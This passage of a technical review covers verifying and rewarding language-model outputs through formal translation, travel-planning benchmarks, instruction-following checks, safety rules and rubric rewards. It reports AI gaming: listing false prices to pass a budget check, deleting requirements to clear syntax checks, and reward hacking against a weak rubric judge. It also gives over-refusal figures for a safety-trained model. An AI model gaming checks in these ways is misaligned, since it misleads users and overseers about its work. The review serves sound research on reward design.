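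They also point out that a sentence can have several correct translations. "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. They cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their own system derives the possible readings from a hand-written grammar of English and accepts a model's formula if it is equivalent to one of them. Its verdicts were nearly always right on several reasoning benchmarks, and it abstains when it can't finish the analysis. But a grammar supplies only the logical structure, so a term like "reasonable care" would still be a name without a definition.

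*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of comparing translations. Its Formal Context Protocol separates conformance, whether an output satisfies a formal reading of a request, from fidelity, whether that reading means what the request means. Solvers can decide conformance. To check fidelity, two language models each write a reading without seeing the other's, and a solver searches for a case that one reading allows and the other forbids. A person then has to judge only that case.

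FCP was tested mainly on hardware designs and computer programs, where errors are easier to establish than in law or medicine. On four hardware designs, the two readings disagreed about 45 requirements, and each time at least one reading was wrong. When the readings agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. One model's own formal checks would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied, while FCP certified none. However, FCP required substantial human review, accepting only 31 of 104 readings without it even on the correct designs.

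FCP failed on one of the programming tasks. The rules for a gift card set a maximum balance of $500, add a $5 bonus to any load of $100 or more, and require the program to reject a load that would take the card over the limit. If someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card, the load is below the limit, but the bonus takes the balance to $500.01. Both readings counted the bonus and rejected the load, as did the programs by all three models that attempted the task. Shashank's reference reading takes the rule literally and accepts the load, so by that standard FCP wrongly certified all three programs.

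The choice of reading belonged to the store, even if the models' reading was arguably the more sensible one. Because the models all agreed, nobody asked the store. FCP had flagged the phrase as ambiguous, but only for one of the two requirements that depended on it. Shashank then had another model write a reading that used the meaning of the flagged phrase that none of the models had chosen. Across ten tasks, this removed all three wrong certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A later rule reduced that 12 to 3. Both fixes came after the failure, so they need a test on new tasks.

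All the readings came from Claude models, which presumably share many habits of interpretation. Shashank concludes that disagreement between readings is a reliable warning and that agreement proves little. A simpler method, telling a model to ask questions before coding, can also find ambiguities. With that instruction and no tools, a model asked a question about roughly 56 of 60 short programming problems that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP raised a question backed by a solver on 34 of the 53 problems it could review.

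### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that applies the same idea to company policies. A language model turns a policy document into formal rules and variables, which people can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. A solver then checks whether the translations agree and compares the claims with the rules. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates the possible results, mostly with questions about employee leave.

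| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Leave requires a year's service, and the employee has 18 months |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | The employee has only 3 months |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim is consistent with them but doesn't follow | The answer doesn't mention a form that the policy also requires |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules conflict | The employee is both full-time and part-time |
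| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree too much | "Can they take leave?", with no indication of who "they" are |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text has no counterpart in the policy's variables | A question about the weather |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeds the service's limits | A very long answer about many benefits |

These categories are much more informative than a pass or a fail. Because the service translates the whole policy in advance, it can also catch some of the exceptions that VeriCoT would miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an airline policy that denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allows refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation didn't treat the second rule as an exception to the first,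 so when asked about denied boarding, the service returned IMPOSSIBLE and the two conflicting rules.

Even a VALID result applies only to the text the service translated into logic. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a student claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The service might return VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, and AWS advises developers to treat such text as a warning.

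An and colleagues measured how much the redundant translations help. They checked each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand.

| Method | Bad answers approved, of 558 | Valid answers approved, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Solver with three translations that must agree | 10 | 169 |
| Three model judges that must agree, no solver | 30 | 366 |

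With one translation, about 92% of the solver's approvals were right, roughly the same as for the model judges. Requiring agreement removed most of the bad approvals, but also nearly half of the good ones. An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrongful approvals. Of the answers the service approved, 5.6% were bad. They note that the soundness measure rewards abstention, and a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

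That trade-off may be good for a company that can pass doubtful answers to staff, but it would be worse for training. If developers rewarded only VALID answers, *J* would be about 0.23 with one translation and 0.13 with three, because most valid answers would go unrewarded. The stricter version might still be the safer reward because it accepts fewer bad answers, but the model would learn slowly from it.

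Human correction helped more than redundancy did. In a test of 62 cases, the share of valid answers that the service approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5% after several hours of work on the airline's policy, and the number of bad approvals fell from two to none. About a third of those cases were not used in making the corrections. Part of the work was deciding what the policy meant. For instance, it offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it.

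AWS advises customers to avoid policies that require the translation step to interpret a value, as a policy based on "reasonable care" would. A developer could define a variable for it and describe it at length, and three models might then agree that Bob took reasonable care, giving the translation a confidence score of 1.0. But the score would measure only agreement among the models, and a tribunal could still decide that Bob should have telephoned from the hospital.

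## Travel planning: requests outside the checker's vocabulary

AWS can advise customers to avoid terms that need interpretation, but a travel service has to take requests as they come. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well symbolic methods handle such requests in *ChinaTravel*, which they have since revised and extended. Several of them also wrote the survey that lists "open concepts" as a challenge. *ChinaTravel* tested planning methods built on existing language models, without fine-tuning. It is still relevant to fine-tuning because it measures how much a symbolic vocabulary can express, and because it provides requests paired with formal translations and a program that checks itineraries, both of which can be used for training.

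### A dining budget as code

In ChinaTravel, a planner receives a request and can search a database of ten Chinese cities with 3,413 attractions, 4,655 restaurants and 4,124 hotels. The planner returns an itinerary that gives the time, place and cost of every activity. A program then checks the itinerary against 25 feasibility rules, which are the same for every trip. For example, each restaurant must exist and be open, and lunch must fall between 11:00 and 14:00.

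The program also checks what the user asked for. Annotators translated each request into a small language resembling Python, with 35 built-in functions that look up things like the type or cost of an activity. A limit of 1,000 yuan on food becomes roughly this:

```
food = 0
for a in allactivities(plan):
    if activity_type(a) in ["breakfast", "lunch", "dinner"]:
        food += activity_cost(a)
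return food <= 1000
```

If the meals cost 120, 380, 60, 190 and 270 yuan, the total is 1,020 and the itinerary fails. Changing the list of meals to "attraction" makes the code limit entrance fees instead, so that request doesn't need a new checker.

The function `activity_cost` reads the cost from the itinerary, which the planner wrote. A planner could therefore pass this check by listing the 380-yuan dinner at 100 yuan. The feasibility rules would detect the false price because they compare prices with the database, so Shao and colleagues also report a score that gives credit for user requirements only if the itinerary is feasible. In one setup, GPT-4o met all the user's requirements in 70.6% of the easy requests, but none of its itineraries for them was feasible. Shao and colleagues suspect that it took shortcuts. A reward based on the user's requirements alone would reinforce such itineraries.

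### From five concepts to open requests

TravelPlanner, an earlier benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has a much smaller vocabulary. Users' requirements involve five concepts: total budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and means of transport. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), an itinerary passes only if it satisfies all five kinds of requirement and eight common-sense rules. A language model wrote the requests from templates, so the requirements are easy to extract.

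Within months of TravelPlanner's release, Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract the requirements and an SMT solver to find an itinerary that met them. The combination succeeded on 97% of requests, compared with 4% for a language model alone. Later methods without a formal solver have come close. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% with GPT-4o.

TravelPlanner has no way to express a limit on food spending, even though its itineraries list what each meal costs. People make many requests of this kind. Shao and colleagues collected 154 requests from student volunteers and another 1,000 through a survey company. The larger set contains 100 types of requirement, 85 of which don't occur in ChinaTravel's synthetic requests.

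Their main method has the same two stages as Hao and colleagues'. A language model translates the request into code, and a search program builds the itinerary one activity at a time, backtracking when it can't continue. The language model also ranks the hotels, restaurants and attractions for the search to try. With DeepSeek-V3, this method produced a fully correct itinerary for 37.0% of the 154 requests and 23.3% of the 1,000. Language models without the search program reached at most 2.6% on the smaller set.

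### Implied meanings

A user who asks for "local cuisine" wants Benbang dishes in Shanghai and Beijing dishes in Beijing. The database has both categories, but the planner must infer which one applies. In the larger human set, 78.4% of the translated statements require this kind of inference, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner.

To measure this step separately, Shao and colleagues removed the names and categories from the correct code and asked models to fill them in. When meanings were implied, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 94% to 76% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 53%.

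These scores measure agreement with the annotators, whose translations are sometimes only proxies for what the traveller asked for. Two travellers to Wuhan asked for the specialities that local people often eat, and the annotated code requires at least one restaurant serving Hubei cuisine. A Hubei restaurant that only tourists visit would satisfy this requirement. Another user was travelling with a child who couldn't eat spicy food, which Shao and colleagues interpret as a requirement to exclude Sichuan and Chongqing restaurants. That rule would reject a Sichuan restaurant with plenty of mild dishes and accept a Hunan restaurant, although Hunan food is also known for being spicy. The database records each restaurant's cuisine and recommended dishes but not how spicy they are, so a model could match the annotators perfectly and still recommend a restaurant whose food is too spicy for the child.

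### New combinations of known concepts

Someone who understands "orange", "cylinder" and "left" can follow an instruction to put the orange cylinder to the left of a bottle, even if they have never heard it before. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) uses this example to explain composition, which means building new concepts from known ones. ChinaTravel's language is compositional, but a model has to find the right combination of concepts for each request.

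Shao and colleagues compared the structure of the models' code with that of the annotated code, ignoring place names. The models got 93% of familiar structures right but only 12% of new ones, which made up 84% of the cases. DeepSeek-V3 matched the annotated structure for 63.9% of requirements with one concept, but for no more than 2.2% of those with two to five.

The comparison is based on syntax, though, and two programs with different structures can do the same thing. For example, "food costs at most 1,000" is equivalent to "food does not cost more than 1,000". The 12% figure may therefore understate how often the code would have worked, just as simple answer checkers reject correct answers in unexpected forms.

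The models could revise the translated code up to five times after a syntax check. The revisions removed errors, but Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B also wrote fewer requirements with each round. GPT-4o ended up with about two fewer requirements per request than DeepSeek-V3. As with theorem statements in Lean, a model can easily remove an error by deleting the requirement that contains it, and the syntax check can't detect the omission.

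### How much of the loss comes from translation

Shao and colleagues conclude that translating requests into code is the primary bottleneck. We can test this because they also ran the search with the annotators' translations. The table gives the percentage of requests with a fully correct itinerary, first with the model's translation and then with the annotators'.

| Requests | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
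|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy (300) | 52.6 → 74.0 | 60.6 → 62.6 |
| Human, smaller set (154) | 37.0 → 45.4 | 27.9 → 40.9 |
| Human, larger set (1,000) | 23.3 → 31.6 | 11.3 → 12.8 |

On the smaller human set, DeepSeek-V3 failed on 63.0% of requests with its own translations and 54.6% with perfect ones. Translation errors therefore explain only a modest part of the failures, and most of the rest seem to come from the search. Even with perfect translations, the search returned an itinerary for only 58.4% of these requests within its five-minute limit. The order in which it tries places also matters, since replacing DeepSeek-V3's ranking with a random order lowered the success rate with perfect translations from 45.4% to 38.3%.

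Other methods did even worse at the planning. One turns the whole trip into a system of linear constraints for a solver. It solved 91.7% of TravelPlanner's requests but only 1.3% of the smaller human set, despite having the correct translations. A two-day trip with just 22 candidate places produced about 600,000 constraints. Another method told a language model exactly which rules its itinerary broke and let it try again. Even with this feedback, the model was fixing at most one error per round after three to five rounds, and its success rate was about 3%.

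Later work also suggests that better planning could improve results a lot. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split each request into transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. A language model plans the four parts in parallel, and a coordinating program sends plans back for revision if together they break a shared limit, such as the budget. This method solved 68.8% of the smaller human set, while Shao and colleagues' method solved 41.6% when Yuan and colleagues reran it. With the annotated translations, which the new method didn't use, the earlier method reached 45.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the new method also extracts requirements differently.

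About 20% of the new method's itineraries were infeasible, and another 11% were feasible but missed something the user had asked for. Translation errors can cause the second kind of failure, and these errors will matter more as planners get better at producing feasible trips. Models may have improved at translation since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, as they have with Lean, so the accuracy figures above are probably out of date.

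### Training on travel checks

No published model seems to have been trained on ChinaTravel's checks. Shao and colleagues put off such training because they lacked computing power and because sufficiently varied examples of tool use are hard to generate.

*Planner-R1* (2025), the closest case, describes reinforcement learning with TravelPlanner's rules. In its basic version, an itinerary earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format and satisfies every common-sense rule and user requirement, and 0 otherwise. The model doesn't receive the common-sense rules, so it has to learn from the rewards that, for instance, two journeys can't overlap. This all-or-nothing reward removes the incentive to invent a low price, since an infeasible itinerary earns nothing. But a weak model will rarely earn a reward, as in the Game of 24.

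The same reward would work on ChinaTravel, but it would train the model to satisfy the annotators' code. For the trip to Wuhan, including one Hubei restaurant would be enough, and the model would have no incentive to find out where local people eat. This matters most when the proxy conflicts with what the user wants, such as when the only nearby Hubei restaurant is a tourist trap.

Training would also not reward a model for saying that a trip is impossible, because TravelPlanner ensures that every request has at least one valid itinerary, and Shao and colleagues did the same for their synthetic requests. Some newer benchmarks include impossible requests. *TREK* (2026) has requests that fail for a known reason, such as a missing route or too small a budget. In *Trip+* (2026), an agent can ask for clarification or reply that there is no solution.

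### Requests the benchmark leaves out

ChinaTravel's human requests are real, but the selection favoured ones that the checker could handle. The questionnaire for the smaller set listed the constraints that the agent could handle, and the developers later removed requests that they couldn't verify with the database. More than 250 volunteers took part and 154 requests remained, though some of the excluded requests were invalid. The success rates therefore apply to requests that somebody managed to express in the checker's language, and they don't measure what share of ordinary travel requests those make up.

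Shao and colleagues argue that the language is easy to extend. To handle requests for scenic routes, developers would add a scenic rating to each attraction in the database and write a short function to look it up. The function is trivial, but someone has to decide what counts as scenic and rate 3,413 attractions.

They also have to decide how to use the ratings. Shao and colleagues suggest maximising the sum across all attractions in the itinerary. Six dull stops rated 2 would then score 12, more than the 10 scored by two beautiful stops rated 5. Averaging the ratings would avoid this, but it would favour a trip with a single stop.

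Conflicts between preferences are harder still, because the language can express "spend less on hotels" and "spend less time in transit", but not how much of one the user would give up for the other. When Shao and colleagues added both wishes to a set of easy requests, average hotel costs fell from 1,440 to 585 yuan, while average transport time rose from 30.3 to 44.8 minutes. Only some travellers would be pleased with that exchange, and many probably couldn't say whether they were until they saw both itineraries.

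### Learning a missing concept

Researchers at Nanjing University, where most of ChinaTravel's developers work, have also studied how a system could add a missing concept by itself. They use abductive learning, a way of training neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with logical rules. Suppose the network reads two handwritten digits as 1 and 2, but the example is labeled as having two even digits. The system looks for a small change that fits the label, such as reading the 1 as a 0, and trains the network on the corrected reading. Several corrections may fit, and *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) warns that training can reinforce a wrong one. Reasoning shortcuts can arise this way.

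The basic method assumes that the rules already mention every concept in the data. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Knowledge Refinement upon New Concepts in Abductive Learning*, dropped this assumption. Their system works as follows:

1. A detector flags inputs that don't resemble any known symbol, and the system labels them "new".
2. A rule-learning program searches for rules that relate the new concept to the known ones.
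3. If a new rule conflicts with an old one, the system narrows the old rule.
4. Abductive learning continues with the revised rules, which improves the network's readings and so the next round of rules.

In one experiment, the input was a chessboard with images standing for the pieces, and the label indicated whether any piece attacked another. The system started with no knowledge of knights. It first learned four rules for how knights attack and eventually learned all of their moves. It judged 98.4% of boards correctly, compared with 93.7% for abductive learning without the new rules.

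Another experiment added the concept "multiples of three" to a system that knew "odd" and "even". The pair 6, 6 fits both "even" and the new concept, but the experiment allowed only one label per example. Simply adding the new rule gave the system two conflicting answers, and its accuracy was 32.3%. Huang and colleagues' system gave the new concept priority and changed the old rule, so two even digits counted as "even" only if at least one wasn't a multiple of three. Accuracy rose to 96.3%.

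The revised rules are consistent and fit the labels, but they imply that 6 and 6 are not a pair of even numbers. The system changed the meaning of "even" to suit a labelling convention. Huang and colleagues point out that this change is unnecessary if an example can have several labels. A similar repair could do harm in a travel planner, for instance if a new category "family restaurant" stopped a place from counting as a Sichuan restaurant.

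The method would also be difficult to apply to travel requests. The chess system could learn about knights because every board came with a correct label and the system could describe the knight's move by combining existing terms for moving one square in each direction. No combination of price, cuisine and opening hours defines "suitable for a child who can't eat spicy food", and itineraries don't come with labels for this unless travellers report back. Huang and colleagues also assume that new concepts belong to the same category as the old ones, and they suggest that human experts check the new rules if the rules are of low quality.

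Mao and colleagues describe a more flexible vocabulary, in which a term can be a small learned classifier instead of an explicit rule. A program can then combine "orange" with "left of" exactly, while a neural network identifies the orange objects. Their approach can learn a new visual concept from one or a few examples. A travel checker could treat "mild food" in the same way. A model would judge each menu, and ordinary code would check that every restaurant qualifies. The code would still be exact, but its result would depend on the model's judgements.

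## Instruction following, safety rules and rubrics: code checks combined with model judges

Developers who train chatbots often combine exact rules with a model judge, because one request may specify both a word limit and a friendly tone. Code counts the words, and a language model judges the tone.

### A word limit and a warm tone

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separates hard constraints, which simple code can check, from soft constraints, which depend on meaning. The hard constraints cover only length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, checks everything else, including style and content.

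The code gives a response 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. The judge does the same for the soft constraints, and the reward is the average of the two scores. Suppose the instruction is "Write to a customer whose parcel is late. Use at most 60 words, include the word 'refund', and sound warm without grovelling." The model writes four drafts:

| Draft | Code | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
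| 52 words, includes "refund", warm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 words, includes "refund", curt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75 words, includes "refund", warm | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80 words, no "refund", curt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With GRPO, the 52-word draft gets an advantage of about 1.41, the 80-word draft gets −1.41, and the curt note and the long letter both get 0, though most customers would mind rudeness more than 15 extra words. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the scores as an alternative. Only the 52-word draft would then get a nonzero score, and training would push the other three down equally.

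The judge relies on whatever sense of "warmth" it absorbed from its training text, so nobody has to define the word. This is an advantage over the travel planner, where a rule against Sichuan restaurants had to stand in for "not too spicy". However, nobody can inspect the rule the judge is using.

Peng and colleagues tested this division of labour on pairs of responses before training anything. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code identified it 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When the worse response broke only soft constraints, code identified it 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. Scores can fall below 50%, presumably because a tie counts as a mistake. QwQ was especially poor at checking lengths and keywords, which a program can check easily.

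### What each half contributes

For training, Peng and colleagues had a model list constraints that each existing response already met. They added these to the original instructions, producing 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. About 78% of the constraints were soft.

They then used GRPO to train a model that had completed only the supervised stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. The table compares the full method with versions that omit part of it. IFEval tests constraints that a program can check, Multi-IF uses conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, including soft ones. All figures are percentages, and the Multi-IF figures are for the third turn.

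| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Judge for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

The last row is the most relevant to open concepts. Training on the code checks alone improved the model on IFEval but lowered its CFBench score from 63% to 59%. The model may have met word limits and keyword requirements partly by neglecting things the code couldn't check. But the paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the four-point drop could be chance.

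Oddly, a model judge that didn't check the hard constraints improved IFEval scores slightly more than code that did. Peng and colleagues suggest that code alone did badly because most constraints in the data were soft. The comparison therefore doesn't show that code is a poor reward for the constraints it covers.

The judge could also replace the code with a loss of only two or three points, even though it has trouble counting. The judge's quality mattered more. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, the full method's IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.9%. But scoring one batch with QwQ took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's verdicts took 120 seconds on one GPU, and the model trained with it reached 80.0%.

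### What the code can express

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give a more detailed picture of what falls to the code. They took 4,999 of Peng and colleagues' instructions and had a language model extract every constraint that fitted a fixed list of checkable types. It found 8,887, or 1.78 per instruction. Their eleven types fall into three groups:

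| What the code checks | Constraints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a given piece of text appears | 3,731 | 42% |
| How many words, sentences, lines or paragraphs there are | 2,873 | 32% |
| How the response or one of its paragraphs begins or ends | 2,283 | 26% |

All of these properties depend only on the characters in the text, not on its meaning. Even the largest group often contains proxies for what the user wants. For example, a user who wants a letter to offer a refund may ask for the word "refund", but a letter that says "we cannot give you a refund" would also pass the check.

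The list understates what programs can check. A program could also test whether a table's columns add up or whether a poem rhymes. Weng and colleagues kept the list short partly for safety, because their system turns users' requests into code and runs it. But they state that their checkers can't verify factual accuracy or sound reasoning, and adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't change that.

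Code makes the reward steadier for the constraints it does cover. Weng and colleagues took 100 instructions with 16 fixed responses each and scored every response ten times. With model judges alone, the top-scoring response met all the checkable constraints 48.0% of the time. Adding code raised this to 69.5%. The judges' scores also varied, so the same response sometimes got a positive advantage in one scoring and a negative one in another. Code reduced the rate of these reversals from 18.6% to 11.8%.

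### Unseen constraints and overall quality

A model might learn to follow only the particular constraints in its training data. Pyatkin and colleagues built the benchmark IFBench to test whether models can also follow new kinds of checkable constraint. Weng and colleagues used it to evaluate four models before and after training.

The reward combines three scores. A judge scores the response against a rubric written for the instruction, a judge also rates the whole response from 0 to 10, and code computes the share of checkable constraints that the response meets. The weight of the overall rating falls to zero over 800 training steps, after which the rubric score and the code score count equally. If an instruction has only one checkable constraint, such as a word limit, that constraint then counts as much as the whole rubric.

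Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 | 13.4 → 21.3 | 37.8 → 44.9 | 50.4 → 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 | 59.4 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 76.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 | 50.8 → 57.3 | 80.4 → 83.3 | 76.3 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 | 35.9 → 39.3 | 77.3 → 82.6 | 74.4 → 79.2 |

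Every model improved on IFBench, so the training carried over to some extent, but scores there are still far below those on IFEval. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B met all the constraints in 87.5% of IFEval's prompts and only 39.3% of IFBench's. Some of this gap may be because IFBench is harder. Peng and colleagues also found that their model improved on most types of constraint in IFEval, including types missing from the training data, though it improved more on the types it was trained on.

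The writing scores also rose, so meeting the constraints didn't obviously reduce quality. But GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, and two of the three parts of the reward also came from model judges, so the models may have partly learned to write in ways that such judges score highly.

Weng and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with and without the code checks. Adding the checks to the two judged scores raised IFEval from 65.7% to 69.2%, IFBench from 19.3% to 21.3%, and WritingBench from 58.4 to 59.3. So code checks don't seem to harm the writing when judges cover the rest of the task.

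Leaving out the code checks may weaken instruction following. Weng and colleagues also tested Rubicon-Preview, which other developers had trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B using rubrics. It scored 8.6 points higher than the original model on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, but 2.7 points lower on IFEval and 2.2 lower on IFBench. The training data differed in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

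### Safety policies as propositions

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had already split a vague goal into small judgements in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely and briefly while still answering harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Earlier methods gave a model judge broad guidelines, such as choosing the less harmful response, without specifying what counts as harmful.

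Mu and colleagues wrote a policy that sorts requests into those to answer, those to refuse, and those that need a gentler refusal, such as a message from someone thinking of self-harm. They broke the desired behaviour into propositions about the response, for example that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to help, or that it criticises the user. For each proposition, a language model estimates the probability that it is true. A formula then combines these probabilities:

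total reward = *R* + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

Here *R* is the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each *φ* is the probability of a single proposition or, in a few cases, of a whole category, such as an ideal refusal. Each *w* is a weight.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated responses whose correct order followed from the policy, then chose weights that put the better response at least 1 point ahead as far as possible. Suppose the reward model gives a preachy refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5, and the judge's probabilities that they criticise the user are 0.9 and 0.05. With a weight of −3 on that proposition, the preachy refusal scores 2.0 − 2.7 = −0.7 and the polite one scores 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35, so the polite one now leads by more than 1 point.

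The two comparison models were one trained on helpfulness alone and one that also learned from human ratings of safety. Researchers labelled the responses without knowing which model had written them. F1 here combines the other two columns, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
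| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards had a higher F1 score, but on a larger set of unsafe prompts, about 4% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. A developer who cares much more about preventing dangerous answers than about avoiding needless refusals could reasonably prefer human ratings.

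The human ratings also contained too few examples of bad refusals, so Mu and colleagues' first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. They repaired the data by hand before making the comparison, but some of the remaining caution may still reflect how they collected it. They argue that such faults are easier to fix with propositions, because a rule change takes effect at once, while new ratings take time to gather.

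The method combines the terms in an explicit formula, so anyone can see that criticising the user subtracts 3 points. Deciding whether each term applies still takes judgement, though some are easier to judge than others. Whether a response contains an apology leaves little room for interpretation. Whether it is judgmental leaves more, and whether it is "helpful", which Mu and colleagues define as complete and accurate, is about as open to interpretation as the original goal.

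Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant parties have already deliberated and agreed on which requests are unsafe, and they don't describe that process. In Weitz's terms, the policy closes the concept of an unsafe request by stipulation, and the judge must apply the stipulation to cases the policy's writers never saw. On 518 responses labelled by the researchers, the largest judge was right about the propositions 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%.

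Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. They suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities like coherence.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

Rubrics extend the approach to tasks with no general policy, by giving each question its own list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. One version of the reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

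An invented rubric for the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" shows how the weights work.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can interfere with some of these tablets | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids saying that the combination is always safe | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests an alternative painkiller | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Recommends asking a pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | No |
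| Explains what ibuprofen does | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 | 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 |

Response A scores higher even though it leaves out the warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, where meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. It also considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group.

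In Gunjal and colleagues' other version, the judge reads the rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It gives the judge back some of the discretion that the rubric had removed, so the judge can treat the missing warning as decisive even though the weights don't make it so. But nobody can then calculate why a response got a 6.

Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with rewards from a judge that scored responses without a rubric, their best version gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

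| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Judge with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved results by 7.8 points over a judge without one, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Rubrics written by people and by models were about equally useful, provided the model had a reference answer to work from. The rubric therefore seems to help mainly by conveying expert knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as "response is concise", and it did worse than rubrics written for each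 question.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so the trained models may have improved on HealthBench partly by learning what this judge accepts. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but more trustworthy in this respect, because that test is multiple choice.

Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using both answer checking for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones outperformed using either reward alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution, which an answer checker would ignore.

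### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A model trained with rubrics can earn undeserved reward when the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared the judges' verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models from different companies. By that standard, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on scientific criteria were wrong approvals and 4.4% were wrong rejections, compared with 5.5% and 2.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

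Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit during training and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weaker judge's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The stronger judge therefore prevented most, but not all, of this kind of reward hacking.

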